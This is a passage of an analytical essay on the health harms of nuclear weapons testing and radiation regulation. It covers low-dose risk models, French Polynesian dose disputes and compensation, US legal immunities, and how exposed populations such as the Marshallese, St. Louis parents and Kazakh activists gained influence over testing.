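Critics of the linear model argue that cells repair most damage from small doses and remove some of the cells they cannot repair. The French Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that the model probably exaggerates the risk of very low doses. Some critics think small doses are beneficial. Critics also cite people who live with high natural radiation, a group the AEC's advisers were already discussing in 1956. A study of about 70,000 residents of Kerala, in India, found no increase in cancer with dose, although its margin of error was wide enough to include a modest increase.

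The best evidence for the linear no-threshold model comes from nuclear workers. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported on about 310,000 of them in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52 percent per gray, and the estimated slope was steeper among workers who received less than 0.1 gray. In 2018 the NCRP reviewed 29 studies and judged that no alternative to the model was more practical or prudent for radiation protection.

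The St. George calculation is worth taking seriously because studies of workers cover doses of that size. The world calculation is much less certain because it extends the linear model to a dose far below any that researchers can test. The ICRP uses that model to set limits but advises against calculating deaths by adding up trivial doses over huge populations. This uncertainty doesn't show that the true number is zero, and the model could also underestimate it.

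### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The linear model leads to a second rule. If every dose carries some risk, it is worth reducing doses even below the limit, as long as the cost is reasonable. Regulators call this rule "as low as reasonably achievable," or ALARA. Unlike a limit alone, it requires an operator to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents.

In a May 2025 order, President Trump called the linear model and ALARA flawed and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, to reconsider them. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. In July 2026 it proposed to drop ALARA while leaving the dose limits unchanged (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Operators would instead follow a "graded approach," with stricter measures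 as workers' doses neared the limit. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear power production, partly to supply data centers for AI.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the change removes ambiguity and does not weaken safety standards. His argument has some merit, since "reasonably" is vague and can lead a company to spend a lot on tiny reductions in dose. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now.

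The American limit for workers is still 50 millisieverts a year, the same as for Nevada test staff in 1957, but most nuclear workers now receive far less. On the linear model, a worker who received the full limit for 40 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 10 percent, compared with 0.4 percent at 2 millisieverts a year. The NRC says its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That is fair for the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, but a worker at the occupational limit would pass 100 millisieverts in just over two years, and Richardson and colleagues found extra cancer deaths below that level.

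The NRC expects industry practice and the remaining rules to keep doses down. Nieh foresees little change at existing large reactors and more change at companies designing small new ones, so any increase in doses would probably come first from the small reactors. In July the NRC said it expected to finish the rule in the coming months, and in late August it was still preparing to abandon ALARA, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

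## Whether elections, courts and a free press reduced the harm

The American, British and French officials who chose test sites and set dose limits worked for elected governments that people could sue and newspapers could criticize. Soviet and Chinese officials faced no contested elections, independent judges or free press. If these pressures matter, θ (the share of harm felt by the decision-maker) should have been higher in the democracies.

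Three predictions follow. The first is that citizens of the democracies received lower doses, because they could vote, sue or talk to a reporter. The second is that their governments disclosed hazards earlier, because reporters and opposition politicians look for them. The third is that those governments sent more of the harm to people without votes. Suppose officials give harm to voters a weight of one half and harm to anyone else a weight of one twentieth. They would then choose 90 units of harm to people abroad (weighted 4.5) over 10 units to voters at home (weighted 5). Elections could therefore protect voters while increasing the total harm.

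### Doses at home

Workers at the Soviet plutonium plant, Mayak, received much higher radiation doses than workers at its American counterpart, Hanford. Mayak also poured waste into a river that villagers drank from, while Hanford stored most of its waste. The Soviet Union took bigger risks with fallout too. The hydrogen bomb it exploded near Semipalatinsk in November 1955 was more powerful than all the atmospheric tests in Nevada combined.

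But the United States had also started earlier, was much richer than the Soviet Union and had not been invaded, so it could more easily afford tanks, filters and spare workers. Hanford released most of its iodine in its first four years, before it cut its emissions, and its total was not far below Mayak's. Mayak's doses stayed high for years after the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union was still behind and hurrying. A rich country that was ahead would probably have had lower doses under either political system.

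France and China both started late, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of politics from that of timing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. According to *French nuclear tests in Polynesia* (Ruff, 2022), France refused to join them and continued until 1974, and only China went on longer, until 1980. Although France was a democracy and China a dictatorship, both were trying to catch up, and both kept testing in the atmosphere after the other three had stopped.

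Thomas Fraise, who studies nuclear secrecy, explained the French choice in sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 9*, 2025). He said that when France left Algeria, it did not yet know how to test underground in the Pacific. Waiting to learn seemed too expensive, so France avoided that expense by accepting harm to other people's health.

### Plutopia

Kate Brown argues in *Plutopia* (2013) that the American and Soviet plutonium cities, Richland and Ozersk, ended up much alike. They housed the permanent staff of the Hanford and Mayak plants and their families. Both governments gave these residents good pay, schools and housing. In return, the residents put up with surveillance, gave up much of their say in how their town was run, and asked few questions about radiation. Temporary workers did much of the dirtiest work and then left, so their illnesses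 appeared elsewhere. Brown estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades.

The two workforces received very different doses. A total in curies is also a poor guide to harm, because it combines substances that decay in hours with others that last for decades, and includes them whether or not they reached anyone.

Brown's account of how the towns worked can be right even though the doses differed. If it is, local democracy cannot explain why Hanford's workers were safer, because Richland's residents had too little local power. The town had no elected city government until 1958, and the federal government owned the houses. Pressure from outside the town might explain the difference, since Hanford's managers worried about bad publicity, but that worry also led them to withhold their figures on contaminated fish. Wealth and an earlier start seem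 at least as likely to explain it.

### How long disclosure took

| Event | First year | What the government eventually published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Green Run at Hanford | 1949 | The fact of the release, in 1986 | 37 years |
| Nevada tests | 1951 | Thyroid doses by county, in 1997 | 46 years |
| Waste tank explosion at Mayak | 1957 | The fact of the explosion, in 1989 | 32 years |
| French tests in Polynesia | 1966 | First dose estimates, in 1997 | 31 years |

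These delays were no shorter in the democracies, but they aren't quite comparable, because a dose estimate takes more work than an admission. The Soviet government admitted the Mayak explosion only after Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship, which is evidence that a freer press helps. China has still published little about doses near Lop Nur.

People in the democracies did learn earlier that the safety of these programs was in dispute. The AEC announced its Nevada tests, a Utah newspaper questioned its assurances in 1953, and Congress held hearings on fallout later that decade. Villagers on the Techa had no comparable announcements, press criticism or hearings. At the French inquiry, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas cited research by Togzhan Kassenova on Kazakhstan, where Soviet doctors acknowledged heavy contamination in internal reports but played it down in letters to local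 governments.

Democratic governments hid harm in similar ways. Fraise told the inquiry that Britain concealed a wind change in October 1956 that sent a radioactive cloud toward Adelaide, a city of 500,000. British officials feared that Australia would end the tests if it knew the harm they caused, so having to answer to a democratic ally gave them a reason to hide it.

Courts and information laws eventually got documents released. The CIA knew about the Mayak explosion by about 1960, but published its reports only in 1977, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Soviet citizens had no similar legal way to obtain documents. In 2013, after a long legal battle with test survivors' groups, the French defense ministry declassified 233 documents on fallout. By then atmospheric testing had been over for decades, so the documents could help with compensation but came too late for precautions.

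### The French poll and the islanders

France decided on 27 July 1962 to build its new test center in Polynesia. According to Fraise, nobody consulted the islanders, and some at first believed the base was for rockets. The authorities ran an information campaign, but only to calm fears about radiation. They banned 77 people from the territory. All but one, including journalists, were banned for opposing the tests. In 1969 the head of local intelligence asked to be told about any foreign scientist who wanted to visit, so that nobody could take independent samples near the atolls.

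Ministers did not always get full information either. When Prime Minister Georges Pompidou opposed a plan to develop a thermonuclear weapon in 1968, the atomic energy commission (CEA) removed the word "thermonuclear" from the papers it sent to the cabinet. Voters can hardly hold ministers responsible for a program when its managers hide its purpose from the cabinet.

In a poll the company Ifop conducted in July and September 1966, 51 percent of French respondents opposed the Pacific tests. The tests had begun on 2 July and continued. Pelopidas found the poll results in the papers of Gaston Palewski, a former minister.

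The poll is good evidence that disapproval alone does not stop a program. It is weaker evidence that the French government ignored voters, because it did not measure how much people cared, and most of them lived on the other side of the world from the tests. President de Gaulle had just won a seven-year term, and a voter who disliked the tests might still have preferred him on everything else. Six years earlier, the government had found a few thousand angry Corsicans much harder to ignore.

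The Polynesians had the most reason to care. They were French citizens and could vote, but even by the mid-1970s there were only about 120,000 of them in a country of more than 50 million.

*Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) reconstructs the aftermath of the first test, Aldebaran, from declassified documents. The fallout took 10 hours and 45 minutes to reach the Gambier Islands. The authorities evacuated a visiting French minister before it arrived but did not warn the islanders. Afterwards, some government employees drank bottled water, while many households drank rainwater collected from their roofs. Officials sent to check the food suggested that it might be necessary to understate the doses to keep the islanders' trust.

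Eight years later, on 17 July 1974, France exploded a small bomb called Centaure. The cloud rose to 5,200 meters instead of the expected 8,500, and the wind carried it toward Tahiti, the most populous island. The cloud took two days to arrive, and again nobody warned the population.

### The dispute over Polynesian doses

In 2006 the CEA's military division, which had helped run the tests, published estimates of the doses. Philippe and colleagues recalculated several of them. The table gives doses in millisieverts (mSv), and those for the Gambier Islands are upper estimates.

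| Test and person | CEA, 2006 | Philippe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aldebaran, Gambier Islands, child aged 1–2, whole body | 9.4 | 24.6 |
| Aldebaran, Gambier Islands, child aged 1–2, thyroid | 78 | 200 |
| Centaure, Papeete area of Tahiti, child aged 1–2, whole body | 1.19 | 2.03 |
| Centaure, Papeete area of Tahiti, adult, whole body | 0.45 | 0.94 |

Much of the difference for the Gambier Islands comes from assumptions about drinking water. For its upper estimate, the CEA assumed that people drank from the village stream system. Philippe and colleagues assumed rainwater instead, which raised the estimated dose from water about twentyfold.

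Philippe and colleagues found apparent mistakes in the CEA's dose estimates for Tahiti. The CEA counted the fallout that landed at a measuring station on 19 July but not afterwards, which made the total too low by a factor of 1.36. A 1974 map showed fallout around Papeete, the capital, at up to 0.3 times the level at the station. Later official copies reduced this to 0.2, and the CEA's calculation used 0.13. Together, these choices could have made the estimates for some parts of the dose about three times too low.

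The small change for adults in Papeete matters because the compensation rules let the government refuse a claim if the person had received less than 1 mSv in a year. On the official figures, about 11,000 people passed that threshold. Philippe and colleagues estimate that more than 110,000 people, roughly 90 percent of the population, could have passed it.

The higher estimate of fallout at the measuring station is solid, since another research team got the same total from the documents. The figure of 110,000 people is less certain. The new estimate for an adult in Papeete is still slightly below the threshold, and only the top of its margin of error, 1.10 mSv, exceeds it. The computer model of the cloud also predicted only about a tenth of the radioactivity measured at the station on Tahiti. The 110,000 is therefore better read as the number of people who may have passed the threshold.

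The CEA has stood by its conclusions and said that its measurements differ from those its critics used. Fraise asked the inquiry why, if so, the CEA had not published its measurements. The government's compensation committee says that international experts validated the 2006 study, but those experts had assumed that its data and calculations were correct.

The dispute is mostly about who can claim compensation, rather than about a large number of deaths. Under the linear no-threshold model, a dose of 1 mSv to each of 110,000 people would cause about five or six fatal cancers. In 2020, France's national medical research institute concluded that it could neither establish nor rule out a link between the nuclear tests and disease in Polynesia.

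### Compensation and the 2025 inquiry

France's 2010 compensation law presumed that fallout had caused a claimant's cancer unless the risk was "negligible," and the authorities rejected 97 percent of claims in the first seven years. Parliament removed the exception in February 2017, and that June France's highest administrative court interpreted the new law as requiring, in effect, payment to almost anyone who had an eligible cancer and had been in the area. Parliament then reduced the government's liability again by introducing the 1 mSv threshold. In June 2020, it applied the threshold to older claims as well, through an amendment to a law on the COVID-19 crisis.

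The 2025 inquiry, by contrast, judged the 2010 law a failure, according to the Sénat's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026). It found that both the "negligible risk" rule and the threshold had unfairly excluded victims to save money. It called on the state to accept full responsibility instead of treating payments as solidarity. By the end of 2025, France had paid 108 million euros on 1,538 claims.

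Mereana Reid Arbelot, a Polynesian member of parliament, wrote the inquiry's report and sponsored the bill that followed. Parliament passed it on 1 December 2026. LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that the government had tried to rewrite the bill earlier that day. According to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026), the law drops the threshold and reopens rejected claims but tightens some residence rules. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) estimates that it could cost 2.3 billion euros over 10 to 20 years, more than 20 times what France had paid before. A small electorate with a seat in parliament did get results, but only 60 years after the first test.

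### Legal shields in the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets Americans sue their government for negligence, except over "discretionary functions," meaning decisions that involve a policy judgment. Someone run over by a government driver can sue, but the exception bars suits over an official's decision about how much to tell people about fallout, even if the official was careless.

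Nearly 1,200 people sued over the Nevada nuclear tests, alleging some 500 deaths and injuries. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as samples and in 1984 ruled for the plaintiffs in nine of them. He found that the Atomic Energy Commission had failed to monitor people properly or tell them what they needed to know. For example, it decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern."

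An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987. Judge Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, wrote that the plaintiffs argued only that the government could have made better plans, and that this was "probably correct" but not enough. The AEC's staff had followed its plans, which were policy decisions. Judge McKay agreed that the law required this result, but called the 1946 act "largely a false promise" for anything much bigger than a car accident. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Judge Copple had dismissed the uranium miners' suit under the same exception for policy decisions.

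The argument for the exception is reasonable. Logan pointed out that officials had weighed public safety against national security, and judges are badly placed to decide whether a country needs to test a bomb. But a judge could have ruled on the failure to warn people about milk without ruling on the tests. The exception also gives an agency's lawyers a bad incentive to prefer vague rules, because the agency can lose a lawsuit for breaking a specific safety rule of its own but not for failing to write one.

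Soldiers face a separate barrier to suing the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), which included the case of a soldier who died in a barracks fire, the Supreme Court ruled that service members cannot sue it over injuries "incident to service." Congress had excluded only combat in wartime, so the Court went well beyond the text of the law. The ruling's defenders argue that lawsuits would undermine discipline and that veterans can claim benefits without proving negligence. Those benefits were little help to atomic veterans, who still had to link an illness to a test where most had worn no radiation badge.

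The timing suggests that these legal immunities could have influenced decisions about testing. The Court decided *Feres* two weeks before Truman approved the Nevada site. In June 1953, less than three weeks after the Harry test dropped fallout on St. George, the Court read the discretionary function exception broadly in a case about a fertilizer explosion. Logan compared the testing and fertilizer programs and described the fertilizer shipments, too, as part of a "crash government program."

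The government was not completely protected from lawsuits. In 1992 Judge Norris and two colleagues let a suit by 220 Nevada test site workers go forward, but their ruling did not establish that the government was at fault.

Even without the shields, the courts would have done little for most people exposed to fallout. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. On the central estimate, radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests caused about one in nine thyroid cancers among the Americans exposed to it. Patients with average exposure would therefore all lose, even though the tests caused some 49,000 cancers. Jenkins tried to avoid this result by asking whether fallout had been a substantial factor. Under the ordinary rule, lawsuits add almost nothing to θ when a hazard slightly raises the risk of a common disease for millions of people.

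### Who received the harm instead

The democracies imposed most of the harm on people with few or no votes. The Pacific sites accounted for more than 99 percent of the combined yield of US atmospheric tests in the Pacific and Nevada. Britain and France conducted no nuclear tests on their European territory.

Geography explains part of this pattern, since neither Britain nor France has a desert at home. The dictatorships, where nobody had a meaningful vote, also tested on the lands of minorities, so officials can prefer to harm people of low status even without an electorate. The Kermadec Islands and Corsica are better evidence that votes had an effect, because voters' objections led planners to choose places whose people had less influence.

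Compensation followed a similar pattern, though the figures are hard to compare. *Uncompensated Harm* (Pollen, Kanhoush and colleagues, 2026) reports that claimants have received almost $2.9 billion under the American compensation law. The Marshall Islands have a $700 million trust fund, which must cover every kind of need. The American program covers many more people, including uranium workers, so the totals do not show that each Marshallese victim received less.

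### How much five countries can prove

Five countries are very few for a comparison of political systems. If politics made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three democracies did better than both dictatorships. China has released too little data to be ranked on doses, and with the Soviet Union as the only dictatorship, that chance rises to one in four. The countries also copied each other's methods, which further weakens the evidence.

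The prediction about people without votes has the best support because it also draws on a comparison within one government. The same French officials treated Corsica and the Sahara differently in the same years. The evidence on doses fits the hypothesis, but differences in wealth and timing could explain it just as well. The democracies allowed public argument earlier, but they were not clearly faster to release the facts that people downwind needed most.

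## How exposed people gained influence over testing

Corsicans stopped a nuclear test site before it opened. Most other opponents of testing learned about the danger only after fallout had landed on them, and few could vote against the officials responsible. Some gained influence anyway by measuring the contamination themselves, finding allies who could vote, or taking their case to an international body. Opponents in Kazakhstan also benefited because the Soviet government, which ran the tests, was collapsing.

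### The Marshallese petitions

On 20 April 1954, seven weeks after the Castle Bravo test, 111 Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations, which had placed their islands under American trusteeship. Eleven of them, including a judge, a medical practitioner and several businessmen, signed for the Marshallese Congress. Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools, told a reporter that an early draft had too many "dangers" in it, so he looked through a dictionary and settled on "lethal."

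The *Petition from the Marshallese People* (US Mission to the United Nations, 1954) first asks for an immediate end to the tests. If the tests are absolutely necessary for the good of the world, the islanders ask the United States to move people to safety beforehand, teach them safety measures, set aside money for lost land and houses, and train local health workers. They point out that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger if they had known not to drink the water, a warning that would have taken little effort to give.

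The UN Trusteeship Council took up the petition in July. Hansard (1954) records that the Soviet Union proposed stopping the tests and India proposed suspending them until the International Court of Justice gave an opinion. The American delegation instead won a nine-to-three vote for a resolution that tacitly allowed the tests to continue.

The islanders petitioned again in March 1956, before the next test series. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (1956) contains their letter and the draft American reply. They wrote that the United States had ignored their first request but partly met the second. They praised the medical care for the people of Rongelap, but nobody had yet paid for Bikini or Enewetak.

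The Americans answered that President Eisenhower had personally decided on the new tests and that no other site was suitable. They promised monitors on 16 islands, evacuation plans, training for health workers and a danger area with no inhabited islands. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, argued that a trust territory belonged to no country, so no country should test weapons there. India lost by nine votes to four. The majority included Britain, which was itself about to test hydrogen bombs in the Pacific, and Australia, which was hosting British tests.

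The Marshallese got a hearing at the forum, but other governments had the votes. American authorities later suspended Heine from the school post, apparently in retaliation. In November 1956 the people of Enewetak accepted $25,000 in cash and a $150,000 trust fund for American use of their atoll. Tests in the Marshall Islands continued until August 1958. When the United States resumed testing in the Pacific in 1962, it used Christmas Island and Johnston Atoll instead. One reason seems to have been the awkwardness of testing in a UN trust territory. If so, the petitions did eventually help the Marshallese, but they also helped shift the risk to the Gilbertese.

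### The Lucky Dragon

Bravo's fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. The boat returned to its home port, Yaizu, two weeks after the test with all 23 crew members ill and its tuna contaminated. Some of the catch went to market in Osaka, where the health department called in the biophysicist Yasushi Nishiwaki, according to the magazine Distillations. Scientists were soon checking tuna from other boats.

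Japanese chemists also analyzed the ash from the boat's deck and found uranium-237. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used that finding to work out that much of the bomb's energy, and most of its fallout, came from splitting ordinary uranium. The United States had kept this secret. The Marshallese had no laboratories and depended on American doctors to explain what had happened to them.

Japan's parliament passed resolutions against the bomb in April. In May residents of Suginami, a district of Tokyo, began a petition to ban hydrogen bombs, and housewives collected many of the signatures. *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* notes that the campaign emphasized mass participation and avoided attacking the government, unlike earlier peace movements. The petition had 14 million signatures by the time Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in September.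 American officials blamed hepatitis from blood transfusions, but he had needed the transfusions because of the fallout. By August 1955 more than 30 million people had signed, about a third of Japan's population.

The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955 without accepting legal liability, and it continued testing. But Japan was an ally whose voters' support the US government needed to keep, and people elsewhere now knew that fallout could reach them through their food.

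By 1958 such pressure was affecting decisions. Eisenhower told weapons scientists that the country faced an "extremely difficult world opinion situation," according to the Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023). John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the political losses from more tests would outweigh the slight military gains. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing late that year and began talks on a treaty.

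### Strontium-90 in baby teeth

The halt lasted until 1961. During it, people in St. Louis, Missouri, began to measure fallout in their own children by testing baby teeth, a method the biochemist Herman Kalckar had proposed in 1958, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions with a half-life of about 28 years, behaves chemically like calcium. It reaches children through milk, as iodine-131 does, but their bodies build it into bones and teeth. The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium-90 it absorbed while forming, so a baby tooth shows the fallout around the time of birth. Collecting the teeth does no harm because children shed them naturally.

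The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of local scientists and other residents, started the Baby Tooth Survey that December. Volunteers handed out forms, and each child who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science." The survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth by 1970, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

The dental school at Washington University sorted the teeth by type and birth year, pooled them into samples and measured the strontium-90 in the crowns. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that the level in a tooth was proportional to the level in milk:

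strontium-90 in tooth = *K* × strontium-90 in milk,

with both levels in picocuries per gram of calcium. For the front teeth (incisors) of bottle-fed children, *K* was 0.63. The figure makes sense given how the tooth grows. About 32 percent of the crown forms before birth. A pregnant woman's whole diet had about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk did, and her body passed on only about 18 percent of that proportion to the fetus. The other 68 percent of the crown forms after birth, when a bottle-fed baby lives on milk and keeps out only about a fifth of the strontium. That gives

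*K* = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64.

The close match is a little less impressive than it looks, because Rosenthal chose 0.8 as a reasonable middle value. But the proportionality held both as fallout rose and as it fell.

| Birth year | Strontium-90 in St. Louis incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) | When these children would usually lose their incisors |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–54 | 0.45 | 1958–62 |
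| 1956 | 2.19 | 1962–64 |
| 1957 | 2.79 | 1963–65 |
| 1958 | 3.46 | 1964–66 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | 1969–72 |

Writers on the survey often report that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born around 1950. The multiple is so large partly because the level around 1950 was close to zero. Compared with children born in 1952–54, the increase was about 24-fold. More importantly, the children born in 1963 still had their baby teeth when the test ban treaty came into force that October, so politicians could have seen only the early part of the rise by then.

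The early results still gave parents a measurement independent of the AEC, something the people of St. George never had. Women Strike for Peace, a movement of mostly middle-class mothers, used this kind of evidence. On 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, an estimated 50,000 women demonstrated in about 60 American cities. They carried signs about milk and strontium-90 and lobbied Congress as mothers with children at risk.

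A child in St. Louis was in much less danger than one downwind of Nevada. But fallout in milk had now reached tens of millions of voters, while the worst of the Nevada fallout had reached a few small towns. In the model's terms, θ, the share of harm felt by the decision-maker, depended more on how many voters knew they were exposed than on the size of their doses.

### What produced the 1963 treaty

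On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three countries could still test underground.

There is good evidence that fear of fallout shaped the treaty. In its preamble, the three governments say they want to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances." In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi argues that the treaty began as an arms control measure and came to serve pollution control as well, a change he traces to a worldwide dispute over the risks. In a televised speech that July, President Kennedy said that deaths from fallout were "not a statistical issue" and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, later gave Women Strike for Peace, the peace group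 SANE, and the chemist Linus Pauling much of the credit for persuading the president.

The survey's own influence is harder to establish. *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, a PeaceVoice opinion piece, reports that Wiesner received information from the tooth study and that the uproar over children clearly influenced Kennedy, but it also acknowledges that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty.

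Public pressure explains the timing less well. Eisenhower had offered to ban only atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan made a similar offer in September 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned both down, and Soviet citizens could not have forced him to accept. In 1962, with the protests at their height, the two superpowers exploded more nuclear devices than in any other year. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban only in July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides and Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech. The magazine editor Norman Cousins, who had carried messages between the two leaders, helped write the speech.

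A partial ban was also easier to agree on because other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. The Americans wanted inspections on Soviet territory to check for underground tests, but the two sides could not agree on how many. A treaty that left out underground tests avoided this dispute. The movement against fallout probably made Western leaders want to stop atmospheric tests, but the timing depended on diplomacy between the superpowers.

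The public got roughly what it had asked for on fallout but much less on disarmament. As PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* points out, pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major public concern. The United States exploded more nuclear devices after the treaty than before it.

France and China did not sign, so the treaty did not protect people in Polynesia or near Lop Nur. Many of them were left in a weaker political position, because the parents who had marched in American cities no longer worried about fallout at home.

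### France before the World Court

Australia and New Zealand were downwind of the French tests when the wind turned, and they could measure the fallout. New Zealand had been building a network of monitoring stations across the South Pacific since 1957, many of them in territories that it or Britain ruled. The International Disarmament Institute's *Fallout on Countries Downwind from French Pacific Nuclear Weapons Testing* describes what the stations recorded after a September 1966 test, which France carried out with President de Gaulle watching, despite warnings that the wind was blowing toward inhabited islands. The next day, radioactive rain fell on Samoa, more than 3,700 kilometers away, and the reading there rose from 0.2 to 370 gigabecquerels per square kilometer.

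The Institute suggests that all 30 million people now living in nine countries where monitors detected fallout may be at elevated risk. This is too broad, because sensitive instruments can detect fallout in amounts that add almost nothing to anyone's risk. Low doses would have seriously weakened a claim for damages over illness. Australia and New Zealand avoided this problem by arguing that France had no right to deposit any fallout on their territory without permission.

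Australia and New Zealand took France to the World Court in May 1973, soon after voters in both countries had elected governments that opposed the tests. New Zealand also sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June the judges voted eight to six to order France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while the case continued. France ignored the order and held another series within weeks. The Centaure test, which contaminated Tahiti, came more than a year after the order.

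During 1974 France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and other officials announced that France's nuclear tests would move underground after that year's series. In December the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Australia and New Zealand had therefore got what they wanted, so it did not need to decide whether atmospheric tests were legal. But it also held that the French statements were legally binding, so France was no longer free to reverse the policy.

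France had already been working on underground testing, so the case probably hastened the change more than it caused it. The Polynesians, who had received the highest doses, were French citizens and could not sue their own government in a court that hears only disputes between states. In 1995, when France resumed underground tests after a pause, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused because the 1974 judgment was about atmospheric tests.

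### The closing of Semipalatinsk

Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had been underground since the 1963 test ban treaty, but they sometimes leaked. In February 1989 radioactive gas from two tests drifted over the military settlement of Chagan, where Geiger counters detected it. Kruzman (2024) recounts in *Long live the test ban* that a pilot at the air base telephoned Olzhas Suleimenov, a well-known Kazakh poet who was running for election. On 26 February Suleimenov denounced the tests on television. Two days later some 5,000 people gathered at the Writers' Union in Alma-Ata, then Kazakhstan's capital, and founded a movement that became known as Nevada-Semipalatinsk. More than a million people signed its petition.

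Activists in the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement wanted the government to close the nuclear test site, clean up the area, publish a map of radiation damage and help the victims. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement (Kazakhstan, USSR), Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990) records that they gained access first, when officials let activists and Soviet reporters attend a test for the first time on 8 July. On 6 August, about 50,000 people gathered near the site and threw stones onto a pile, following a Kazakh custom of casting stones at evil.

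Testing continued, with explosions in September and twice in October. By then the movement had the support of coal miners in Karaganda, who had more leverage than poets and threatened to strike. After the explosion of 19 October, the miners and activists declared that one more test would bring all the major enterprises in Kazakhstan out on strike (quoted in Sorbello and Fisk, *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon*, 2025). No further tests took place at Semipalatinsk. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing (Nevada-Semipalatinsk antinuclear campaign), 1989-1991* reports that Soviet officials admitted canceling 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989 because of the movement.

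Sorbello and Fisk write that the Soviet parliament resolved in November 1989 to close the site, but according to the database, the resolution did not have the votes to pass. The database's account fits better with the government's offer in early 1990 to hold 27 more tests and close Semipalatinsk by 1993. The activists rejected that offer.

They also rejected a proposal to look into moving tests to Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and formed a joint committee with opponents of testing there. They went further in this respect than the Corsicans, who had asked only to be spared themselves. The Soviet Union still held its last test at Novaya Zemlya, in October 1990.

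How much credit the movement deserves is disputed. Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections and stopped all testing for a year and a half in the mid-1980s. The historian Togzhan Kassenova told Kruzman that plans to limit testing were under way before 1989, but that even a few more years of tests would have done harm. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, quietly supported the movement and had an interest in taking power from Moscow. He closed the site by decree on 29 August 1991, days after a failed coup had badly weakened the Soviet government.

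The Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement best explains why testing stopped suddenly in October 1989, since the government had scheduled more tests and wanted to hold them. The collapse of Soviet power better explains why the halt became permanent. People near Semipalatinsk had been ill and afraid for decades, and their doctors had tried to alert Moscow, but testing had continued. By 1989 residents could speak on television, vote for a critic of the tests and stop the supply of coal.

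### New Mexico and the compensation law

Compensation is also a rough measure of who has influence. The US Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* explains that Congress created the compensation program after appeals courts dismissed lawsuits over the tests and the uranium mines. The 1990 law offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived in parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah was one of its main sponsors. The law left out the people who lived downwind of the Trinity test in New Mexico, who were the first Americans exposed to fallout.

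New Mexicans formed their own group, the Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium, in 2005. They collected family histories of cancer and pressed Congress for years. An alliance with Missouri, where waste from processing uranium for the bomb had contaminated Coldwater Creek, near St. Louis, finally won them coverage under the federal compensation law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted the law to cover people there, and in July 2025 Republican leaders put the expansion into a tax and spending bill. New Mexico's two senators, both Democrats, had long fought for the downwinders but voted against the bill, which passed the Senate by a single vote and so depended on Hawley's support.

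Eligible downwinders can now receive $100,000 if they file a claim by 31 December 2027. The 2025 law left out Colorado, Montana and Guam, which the Senate had voted to include in 2024.

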